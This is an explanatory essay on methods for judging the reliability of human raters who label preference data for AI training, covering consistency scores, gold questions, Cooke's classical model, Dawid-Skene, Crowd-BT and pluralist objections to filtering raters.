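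Repeating pairs suits a small, stable workforce much better than a large, casual one, because the proportion of extra work depends mostly on how many labels each rater produces. Repeating 20 pairs adds only 2 percent to the work of a rater who labels 1,000. But the average rater in NVIDIA's collection produced only about 20 to 30 labels. Giving each of the 6,400 raters 20 repeats would have required about 128,000 extra labels, which could have doubled the size of the project.

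Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing is expensive but argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative. They do not establish how much testing a developer needs to noticeably improve the data. A sensible compromise would be to give every rater a few repeated items, and more to those whose early results are poor or unclear.

### Checking consistency without repeats

A developer can also look for contradictions between a rater's answers to different pairs. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three choices. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of label positions, uses an older coefficient that equals 1 when a person makes no such circular choices and falls towards 0 as they make more. According to the paper, circular choices can result from incompetence, wandering attention or items that are too similar.

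*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) used a related check on five people who compared counter-narratives, which are replies written to rebut a claim. For each claim, each person judged 170 of the 8,385 possible pairs. The researchers derived a ranking from each person's choices and found that 83 to 89 percent of the choices agreed with it. Each of the 130 replies appeared in only two or three of a person's comparisons, and a ranking built from so few would fit even random choices fairly well, so the researchers compared the results with a chance baseline. The choices were significantly more consistent than chance in 34 of 45 tests.

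These methods need at least three responses to the same prompt. Most preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt, and a rater's choices on different prompts can't contradict each other.

### Ranking judges with fuzzy preferences

Herowati and colleagues combined this idea with the CWS ratio to avoid repeats altogether. In their method, a judge scores every pair of alternatives from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the judge is indifferent, 1 means an absolute preference for the first alternative, and 0 means an absolute preference for the second. Mathematicians call these graded answers fuzzy preference relations.

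The method assumes that strengths of preference add up, so the judge's preference for painting 1 over painting 3, p₁₃, should equal p₁₂ + p₂₃ − 0.5. The method can then check each direct answer against estimates from the judge's other answers, using these estimates in place of repeated judgements.

Herowati and colleagues illustrate this with five invented experts judging the beauty of four paintings. Expert 4 gives p₁₂ as 0.40, a slight preference for painting 2. But Expert 4's comparisons with painting 3 imply 0.80 + 0.40 − 0.5 = 0.70, and those with painting 4 imply 0.70 + 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.85. Both indicate a preference for painting 1. The method treats 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85 as three scores for the same item. Some estimates fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method rescales all the values to fit. It then divides the variance between comparisons by the variance within them.

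| Expert | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 22.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.145 | 0.003 | 52.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.039 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.005 | 18.8 | 3 |

Expert 2 is the most consistent but ranks below Expert 3, who distinguishes the paintings much more sharply. Herowati and colleagues include discrimination mainly because consistency alone would give a perfect score to someone who answered 0.5 every time.

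The experts and their answers are invented, so the example shows that the calculation works, but not that it identifies good judges. Six comparisons are also very little evidence. If judges answered at random around 0.5, roughly one in four would match or beat Expert 4's ratio.

The assumption that preferences add up causes a more serious problem for preference labelling. Suppose a judge has a clear ranking of the four paintings and answers 1 whenever the higher-ranked painting comes first. If p₁₂ and p₂₃ are both 1, then p₁₃ should be 1.5, which the scale doesn't allow. The method counts the gap between 1.5 and the judge's answer of 1 as inconsistency and gives this judge a ratio of only 5.0, far below that of Expert 5, who is more hesitant. Binary choices cause the same problem, so the method needs graded preferences, and even then it penalises judges who use the ends of the scale.

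The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from six for four alternatives to 21 for seven. Herowati and colleagues recommend the method only for sets of up to seven alternatives, give or take two.

### RobotEQ 3.0

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used real repeats to weight people by their consistency. The study tested whether AI models could predict what a particular person would like a robot to do. Ten participants each looked at 1,800 scenes, such as a wheelchair user at a crowded tourist attraction, and selected one or more of five possible actions, with an average of 2.24 per scene.

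The researchers chose 20 of the scenes at random and showed them to every participant a second time, with the same question and possible actions, without marking them as repeats. Giving everyone the same 20 scenes makes the comparison fairer, because no participant gets an easier set. The repeats added only about 1 percent to each participant's work.

The consistency score is the share of a participant's decisions that stayed the same the second time. Each participant decides whether to select each of five actions in 20 scenes, making 100 decisions. If 80 stay the same, the participant's weight is 0.80. Zhang and colleagues use these weights when they average a model's results across the ten participants, so correct predictions about consistent people raise the average more. The weights don't affect the training of any model or the results for any one participant.

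This weight has no term for discrimination. RobotEQ's participants could select as many actions as they liked, so one who selected all five in every scene would get the maximum weight of 1 without expressing any preference between them. The swapped pairs described earlier prevent this because the rater has to pick one of two responses.

The weight also depends on how many actions a person selects. Someone who picks one action at random in each scene will repeat 68 percent of their decisions by chance, mostly because they leave the same actions unselected, while someone who picks two at random will repeat only 52 percent. A participant who ignores the scenes could therefore keep more than half the weight of a perfectly consistent one.

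Zhang and colleagues could also account for discrimination, without collecting more data, by recording each selected action as 1 and each unselected action as 0 and then calculating the CWS ratio. Suppose two participants both have a weight of 0.80, but one selects 45 of the 100 actions each time and the other selects 20. Their CWS ratios are about 4.0 and 2.2. The second participant's consistency is less impressive because someone who selects so few actions would repeat most of their decisions by chance.

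## The second view: score raters by agreement or known answers

A rater who consistently scores responses by length can have a high CWS ratio even when the scores are wrong. To catch such a rater, a developer needs an outside check, either questions with known answers or the judgements of other people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes both checks as standard, with developers screening raters by how well they agree with each other and with experts.

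Qualified people need checking too. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reviews 33 applications of a method in which experts give ranges for quantities the researchers can check. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning roughly that the true values fell inside their ranges as often as they should have.

The check also has to come from outside the group whose labels trained the model. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it. A good result would show that the model had learned to satisfy those raters, but not that the raters had judged what the developer cares about.

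### Gold questions

A gold question is an item whose correct answer is already known. The developer mixes some gold questions into a rater's work and counts how many the rater gets right.

The simplest way to make gold questions is for researchers to label some items themselves. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, suggest using pairs that more than ten raters have judged, with at least 90 percent choosing the same side. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and recommend that experts then remove the doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, when they took the tenth of pairs on which the reward model was most confident, it matched the recorded label more than 90 percent of the time.

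Gold questions are good at catching people who don't read the responses. Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 4 chance of getting two gold pairs right, but only about a 1 in 100 chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Separating decent raters from good ones is harder. On 20 gold pairs, a rater who is right 80 percent of the time will score at least as high as one who is right 90 percent of the time in about a quarter of tests.

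Gold questions with very clear answers are also easy, so a rater can get them all right by paying attention and still be unable to choose between two competent answers to a hard question. Using a reward model to select the questions adds another risk. If the model has learned to favour long answers, some of its most confident predictions will be for pairs in which one answer is much longer, and raters who share this bias will score better on the test.

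### How raters spot the test

Raters who can recognise gold questions can save their effort for them. They may recognise a question by its odd format, or because several raters have seen and discussed it. Liu and colleagues recommend making gold questions look like the rest of the work and using a few dozen to a hundred of them, since a small set is easier to exploit.

They tested the second recommendation on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. For 45 people, the gold pairs looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, which is a common attention check in surveys.

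| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

With both types, the raters who passed were more accurate. The ordinary-looking questions separated the groups by 4 points more, but with only seven other pairs per person, that difference could easily be chance. Even if half of each group had passed, the margin of error would be larger than 4 points. The instructed checks were also flawed, because the published version of one tells raters to select a response that explains how to humiliate an ex-partner online, so a rater who followed the main instruction and chose the safer response would fail.

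Bonuses create a subtler problem, because raters can adjust their effort to the test. If effort were fixed, the risk of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of gold questions. But a longer test is more predictable, so a rater can relax until their accuracy is just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract of this kind, a rater who works as hard as the developer wants still has a chance of missing the bonus that shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where *n* is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts that chance by a little more than half.

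Developers can also use gold questions to train raters instead of testing them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* compared several quality-control methods on a task of drawing boxes around objects in images. Quality improved only with openly marked gold questions that gave workers feedback on their accuracy as they went along.

### Screening raters before they start

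OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT in 2022 went beyond the 75 percent cut-off that Coyne reports. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates took four tests:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared their answers with their own.
- They ranked several model responses to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers.
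- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The soft cut-offs were 75 percent agreement on each of the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, partly because the fourth test has no right answer.

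A rater's agreement with researchers can change when the researchers change their standard. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A candidate who tended to prefer a cautious, accurate answer to a more helpful one could have disagreed with the first standard and agreed with the second.

AI companies have not settled on tests of this kind. NVIDIA screened its raters by credentials. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, wrote in 2025 that the industry relied on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks.

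### Cooke's classical model

Gold questions can also determine how much weight each person gets. The best-studied example is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for combining experts' estimates of unknown quantities. Researchers ask each expert about the quantity of interest and about several "seed" quantities from the same field, whose true values the researchers know or will soon learn. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) uses the example of the percentage of children in Europe who will be unvaccinated in 2030. An expert might answer 0.5, 2.5 and 7, meaning a 5 percent chance that the true figure is below 0.5, a 50 percent chance that it is below 2.5 and a 95 percent chance that it is below 7.

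These three numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. The model measures the mismatch between these expected shares, *p*, and the actual shares, *s*, over *N* seed questions:

Mismatch = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. If there are ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in an expert's four ranges, the score is 0.83. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too narrow might get 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a score of 0.002.

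An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It multiplies the two scores, gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Information plays much the same role as discrimination in the CWS ratio, but calibration usually affects the weights far more. If the overconfident expert in the example were three times as informative as the other, they would still get less than 1 percent of the weight.

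*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews comparisons of these weights with equal weights. In the largest comparison, which covered 62 studies, researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the studies, and their combined calibration and information score was on average about 2.5 times as high. The same score determines the weights, which favours the method somewhat, but the researchers also found a comparable advantage in how close the central estimates were to the truth.

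Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. A similar analysis of 40 studies also found no significant difference.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it raises the weight of whoever answered that question badly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 percent, and half the tosses land heads. The experts did equally well, so weighting them by how well they predicted the tosses should give a combined forecast of 50 percent. If we remove one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for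 heads rises to 68 percent. We then test that forecast on the removed toss, which landed tails. Cooke is defending his own method, but the argument is sound, and the 62-study comparison avoids the most severe bias by also holding out larger groups of questions.

The weights can be very sensitive to individual questions. In one study with 23 seed questions, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which single question was removed. Short tests are also unreliable. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time will outscore a perfectly calibrated expert on calibration in 24 percent of five-question tests and 14 percent of ten-question tests.

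Calibration may also be the wrong thing to reward in preference labelling. If a developer only wants to know which response is better, a rater's plain accuracy on gold pairs is a better guide. Cooke compares two forecasters who each give a chance of rain for each of 1,000 days, with their forecasts spread evenly between 5 and 95 percent. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50 percent and never when it is below. Cooke rightly calls the second forecaster's probabilities inaccurate, but someone who only needs to know whether it will rain would be right every day with the second forecaster and on only 75 percent of days with the first.

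### Dawid-Skene: estimating accuracy without known answers

If several raters judge the same items, a developer can estimate each rater's accuracy without gold questions. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for medical records, where a patient's true answer may be unknown. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* gives a modern example in which several anaesthetists rate the health of the same patients.

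The model assumes that every item has a true label that nobody observes. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true label. Here is an invented rater who tends to click on the left:

| | Chooses left | Chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Left response is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Right response is better | 0.40 | 0.60 |

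If the better response is equally often on each side, this rater is correct 77.5 percent of the time. That single figure hides the fact that one of their answers is more informative than the other. When they choose left, the odds that the left response is better rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. When they choose right, the odds that the right response is better rise by a factor of 0.60 / 0.05, or 12.

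The difficulty is that we need the true labels to estimate the matrices and the matrices to estimate the true labels. Dawid and Skene's solution is to alternate between them:

1. Start with a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority vote on each item.
2. Treat those labels as true and calculate each rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
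4. Recalculate the matrices from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a widely available version of the procedure, calculating the labels is the E-step and calculating the matrices is the M-step. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure".

In the E-step, the probability that an item's true label is *c* is proportional to:

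(share of items with label c) × (rater 1's probability of giving their answer if c is true) × (the same for rater 2) × …

Suppose one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 prefers response A, two raters with accuracies of 0.6 prefer response B, and each response was equally likely to be better beforehand. The first rater's choice favours A by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1. Each of the others favours B by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and together they favour B by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1. The odds for A are therefore 9 / 2.25 = 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, whereas a majority vote would have chosen B.

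In the next M-step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a mistake for the first rater, and as 0.2 of a correct answer and 0.8 of a mistake for each of the other two. If a rater judges ten items and their correct-answer fractions add up to 8.7, their new estimated accuracy is 0.87.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their mistakes are independent once we know the true label. If the two weaker raters both chose B because it was longer, they provide little more evidence than one rater would. If we count them as one rater, the odds for A become 9 / 1.5 = 6, a probability of about 0.86.

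### Crowd-BT: adding rater accuracy to Bradley-Terry

Dawid-Skene treats every pair as a separate question. Chen and colleagues' method, Crowd-BT, instead gives every response a quality score, as the Bradley-Terry model does, so it can learn from a pair that only one person has judged if the responses also appear in other pairs. It adds one number for each rater, η (eta), which is the probability that the rater reports the true preference:

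P(rater prefers A to B) = η × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − η) × σ(s_B − s_A)

If η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If η is 0.5, the probability is always 0.5, so the rater's labels have no effect on the quality scores. If η is 0, the model reverses every label. For values of η above 0.5, the formula is equivalent to the one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, with *q* equal to 2η − 1, so it also allows for careless mistakes on easy pairs.

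Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 12,728 comparisons by 624 people, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. The method put 69.8 percent of document pairs in the correct order, compared with 68.2 percent for ordinary Bradley-Terry and 66.9 percent when they first took a majority vote on each pair. A variant that gave each rater a different amount of noise, much like a rater slope, reached 68.6 percent. The gains are small, probably because most raters were good, since the method estimated that about half were perfect. In a simulation where raters were right only two-thirds of the time on average, accuracy rose from 80.0 to 86.9 percent.

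They also used the model to decide which rater should judge which pair next, using some early labels to test raters. This approach reached 90 percent of the best accuracy at 3 percent of the full labelling cost. Researchers still compare newer methods with Crowd-BT, as in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026).

### Trust, ignore or reverse a rater

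Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a signed trust value for each rater while training a reward model. Their formula is:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α × (R_A − R_B))

R is the reward model's score, and α (alpha) is in effect a rater slope that can be negative. A positive value means the rater tends to agree with the reward model, a value near zero means their labels are uninformative, and a negative value means their labels should be reversed. Raters don't need to judge the same pairs, because their labels all train the same reward model.

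The experiments used simulated raters to train simulated robots. In the main test, three of the four raters were reliable and the fourth had systematically reversed preferences. On a manipulation task called Sweep-Into, the robot trained with signed trust succeeded about 85 percent of the time. The best rival method succeeded about half as often, and a method that gave all raters equal weight almost never succeeded. On a running task, signed trust scored about 800 and the best rival at most 570. However, Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods, which identify individual bad labels, were not designed for a consistently reversed rater.

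A rater who reverses their answers can be more useful than one who answers at random. With two reliable raters, two random ones and 500 comparisons, a walking robot scored 533 when the fifth rater was reversed and 263 when the fifth was random. The gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons. This fits the first view of rater scoring, since reversing a rater's answers doesn't change their CWS ratio. But a rater who reversed their answers only some of the time got a trust value near or slightly above zero.

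The labels alone don't determine the direction of the reward scores, because reversing every reward score and every trust value gives exactly the same probabilities. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, which lets the majority set the direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, the method found the correct direction every time, but it never did with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. When most raters were reliable, starting from large random rewards instead reduced the success rate from 100 to 36 percent.

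Real raters rarely reverse each other's ratings exactly, though someone who misreads the scale might. Mistakes that many raters share are a more realistic threat.

### When most raters make the same mistake

Weiss and Shanteau's objection to consensus also applies to Dawid-Skene. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs, and the longer response is worse in 30 of them. Four raters always choose the longer response, and the fifth is always right. The majority vote picks the longer response every time, so Dawid-Skene begins by giving the four an accuracy of 100 percent and the fifth 70 percent. Their true accuracies are 70 percent for the four and 100 percent for the fifth. Further rounds won't correct the estimates, because they already fit the labels perfectly.

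Defenders of this approach can reply that a few known answers will break the tie, and Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When their simulated raters were right only a third of the time on average, Crowd-BT ordered 10.9 percent of pairs correctly if it started by assuming that every rater was reliable, and 89.7 percent if it started with each rater's score on five gold pairs.

But those simulated raters made their mistakes independently. Suppose our five raters take a test of 50 gold pairs with the same mix as the rest. The four each get 35 right, and the careful rater gets all 50. If we add one success and one failure to each rater's score, so that nobody's estimated accuracy is 100%, the careful rater outweighs the other four by about 2 to 1 on the disputed pairs. After one more round of Dawid-Skene, the four outweigh the careful rater by almost 30 to 1, because the model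 treats their constant agreement as independent confirmation, which soon outweighs the gold results. To prevent this, a developer could keep the raters' accuracies fixed at their gold scores, or write gold pairs that test for the suspected bias.

Recruiting raters with different habits also helps. If careful readers replaced two of the four length-based raters, the majority would be right on all 30 disputed pairs, and Dawid-Skene would estimate each rater's accuracy correctly. A developer who doesn't know the raters' biases can at least avoid hiring them all from the same place and training them in the same way.

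All of these remedies assume that the disputed pairs have a right answer. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenting rater's preferences only makes sense if all raters share an underlying goal. If the dissenter holds a legitimate minority view, the method would record the opposite of what they prefer.

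## The third view: filtering raters changes whose preferences count

Researchers still remove raters for disagreeing with the rest. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one of them because that person's agreement score with the other five was 0.49, while those five scored 0.56 among themselves. The excluded rater may have been careless, but someone in any group of six will agree least with the others.

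Pluralists, who want AI systems to reflect people's different values instead of one averaged view, object to filtering raters. They argue that raters often disagree on contested questions because they have different values or read the question differently, so removing the dissenters changes whose preferences the model learns.

### How one quality score can silence a minority

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three possible explanations for disagreement: a badly designed task or poor raters, ambiguous text, and differences in raters' perspectives. An agreement score penalises a dissenting rater equally in all three cases. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that such scores give developers an incentive to remove dissenters, and that developers then mistake the resulting agreement for quality.

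Hate speech is an example. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) describes coded language that most raters miss but members of the targeted group recognise. Suppose one in five raters recognises a coded insult, and five randomly chosen raters judge each message. Even if everyone answers carefully, a majority will recognise the insult in only about 6 percent of messages. A developer who scores raters against the majority vote, or against Dawid-Skene's single true label, will give the lowest scores to the raters who recognised the insults.

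When some raters know something that the others don't, an expert could in principle settle the disagreement. Other disagreements can't be settled this way. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places labelling tasks on a scale. The scale runs from tasks like counting how often a name appears in a document, where disagreement means that somebody made a mistake, to tasks like identifying sexist or political language, where raters have to draw on their own beliefs. Image classification is in the middle, because clear instructions help but some images are ambiguous.

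Kraus and Kroll also warn against forcing agreement on subjective tasks. They describe how researchers at UCLA, who wanted high agreement between raters, classified television programmes by violence. The raters did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

The pluralist objection is therefore weak for arithmetic but strong for judgements of harm or political neutrality. A developer who gives each rater a single score across both kinds of task can't tell whether a low-scoring rater made mistakes in arithmetic or held unusual views on harm or neutrality.

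### When one rater finds both answers defensible

A single rater can also consider more than one answer to an item reasonable, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Someone judging whether a comment is toxic might think "yes" is right if the writer was serious and "no" if the writer was joking. If the form accepts only one answer, the developer never learns that the rater thought the other was also reasonable.

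Suppose half of the raters answer "yes" and half answer "no". Each rater may find only their own answer defensible, or they may all find both answers defensible and choose at random. Both situations produce the same data. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a developer can't work out from forced choices which answers raters found defensible, unless the task instructions specify what to do when several answers fit.

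This affects consistency scores too. Two raters with the same opinions might have clear preferences on 70 percent of pairs and find both responses defensible on the other 30 percent. When torn, one picks at random and the other always picks the shorter response. If they judge every pair twice, the first has a repeat agreement of 85 percent and a CWS ratio of about 5.7, while the second has perfect repeat agreement and an infinite ratio, even though they differ only in how they break ties.

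Guerdan and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of AI judges, using 11 rating tasks and eight language models. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when they compared the full sets of defensible answers, but second worst when they compared forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first on forced choices, was 30 percent worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions. The researchers had no record of which answers the human raters found defensible, so they calculated results under a range of assumptions. The 30 percent figure indicates how large the error could be rather than its usual size.

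The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. In the study that left out the sixth rater, 63 percent of the remaining disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two raters both made a definite choice, they usually agreed. Developers can also ask raters to select every defensible answer, although this takes more effort. Those who already have forced-choice labels can collect both kinds of answer for a small sample and use it to adjust the rest. A sample of 100 items worked almost as well as complete data in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments.

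### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's values differ, but argue that a developer should first ask whether a rater's answer expresses a preference at all. They distinguish four types of answer, illustrated here by sets of scores that individual raters gave to the same reply.

| Type | What produces the answer | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
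| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the task or isn't paying attention | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real value or taste, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

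The rater who gave the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both are reasonable views. A filter based on consistency would penalise both this rater and the one who scored the greeting at random.

The same filter would not detect when raters consistently interpret "helpful" differently, some as informative and others as supportive. If a user's father has died, one rater might always pick the response that explains how to register the death while another always picks the one that offers comfort, so both can have equally high CWS ratios.

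The developer needs to know why the raters differ. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate if the raters have different values. If the raters only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

### What Ghafouri and colleagues measured

They looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. One was PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects. The participants scored replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so participants couldn't remember and repeat a number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds some noise to each person's scores.

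The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The researchers chose many borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement instead of averaging it away.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. In the most extreme PluriHarms case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing in different words.

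They also reported that the less consistent raters in PluriHarms judged harm more leniently, by 13.2 points on average, and that removing these raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. If these results hold, a developer who filters raters for consistency may also make the model stricter without intending to. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers measured inconsistency.

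### Similar prompts are not identical items

In PRISM, the prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71 pairs, the person scored two different replies, and one may have been better. An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs. That larger set probably includes many pairs of different replies to the same prompt, since participants scored up to four replies to each opening message.

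In the 44 cases where the prompt, reply and model were all the same, the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. This classification relies on their judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

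Some of the 44 cases may be identical replies rated side by side rather than on separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model together, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. A participant who saw two identical replies might have scored them differently because the task seemed to require picking a better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a cleaner test because it showed people the same comparison again after three days.

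The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent. The other four differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of these, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. About half of the raters scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, yet the 35.7 percent figure includes these answers as inconsistent.

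Across the four unequal pairs, raters gave about 106 answers of this kind, which is 44 percent of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate of sensitivity to wording. Raters' scores within these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. That is still a lot, although three pairs are too few to show how common such sensitivity is in preference data generally.

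The fixed 15-point threshold also makes raters look more consistent near the ends of the scale, so it favours very lenient and very strict raters. A rater who gives the first prompt in an equivalent pair a 6 can't go 15 points lower on the second, and a rater who gives it a 95 can't go 15 points higher. For one pair of harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, the average score was about 6, and 89 percent of raters scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other. Only 63 percent did for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, with averages near 49.

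### Are consistent raters really stricter?

The 13.2-point result doesn't use the 15-point threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater in each theme:

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

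They treat a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio around 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Dividing by the rater's own variance makes sense because otherwise anyone who used only a narrow part of the scale would look consistent.

But the prompts within a theme are different items. If a rater gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for self-harm instructions, the ratio rises, although the rater has noticed an important difference. A rater who gives both prompts 95 looks more consistent. The CWS ratio works in almost the opposite way. It would count the first rater's spread as discrimination and measure inconsistency only from repeated scores for the same prompt.

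The limits of the scale can also make strict raters look more consistent. Suppose a strict and a lenient rater perceive the same differences between ten prompts and make no random errors. The strict rater adds 30 points to every score and the lenient rater subtracts 30, but scores must stay between 0 and 100.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Five serious prompts on one theme | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 |
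| Five milder prompts on other themes | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 |
| Variance within the serious theme | 80 | 250 |
| Expected variance of five random scores | 468 | 468 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The lenient rater's ratio is three times as high only because the strict rater has reached the end of the scale and can't distinguish the three worst prompts. In a theme made up of mild prompts, the lenient rater would look more consistent instead. The net effect in PluriHarms depends on the themes, but categories such as child harm and criminal activity probably contain more of the serious prompts. Some of the 13.2-point gap could therefore come from the calculation. Giving raters the same prompts more than once would show how much of the gap is real.

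The reported figure for reversed verdicts, 18.6 percent, also needs correcting. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The reported figure appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent, but a developer who filters out inconsistent raters would get only the 17 reversals.

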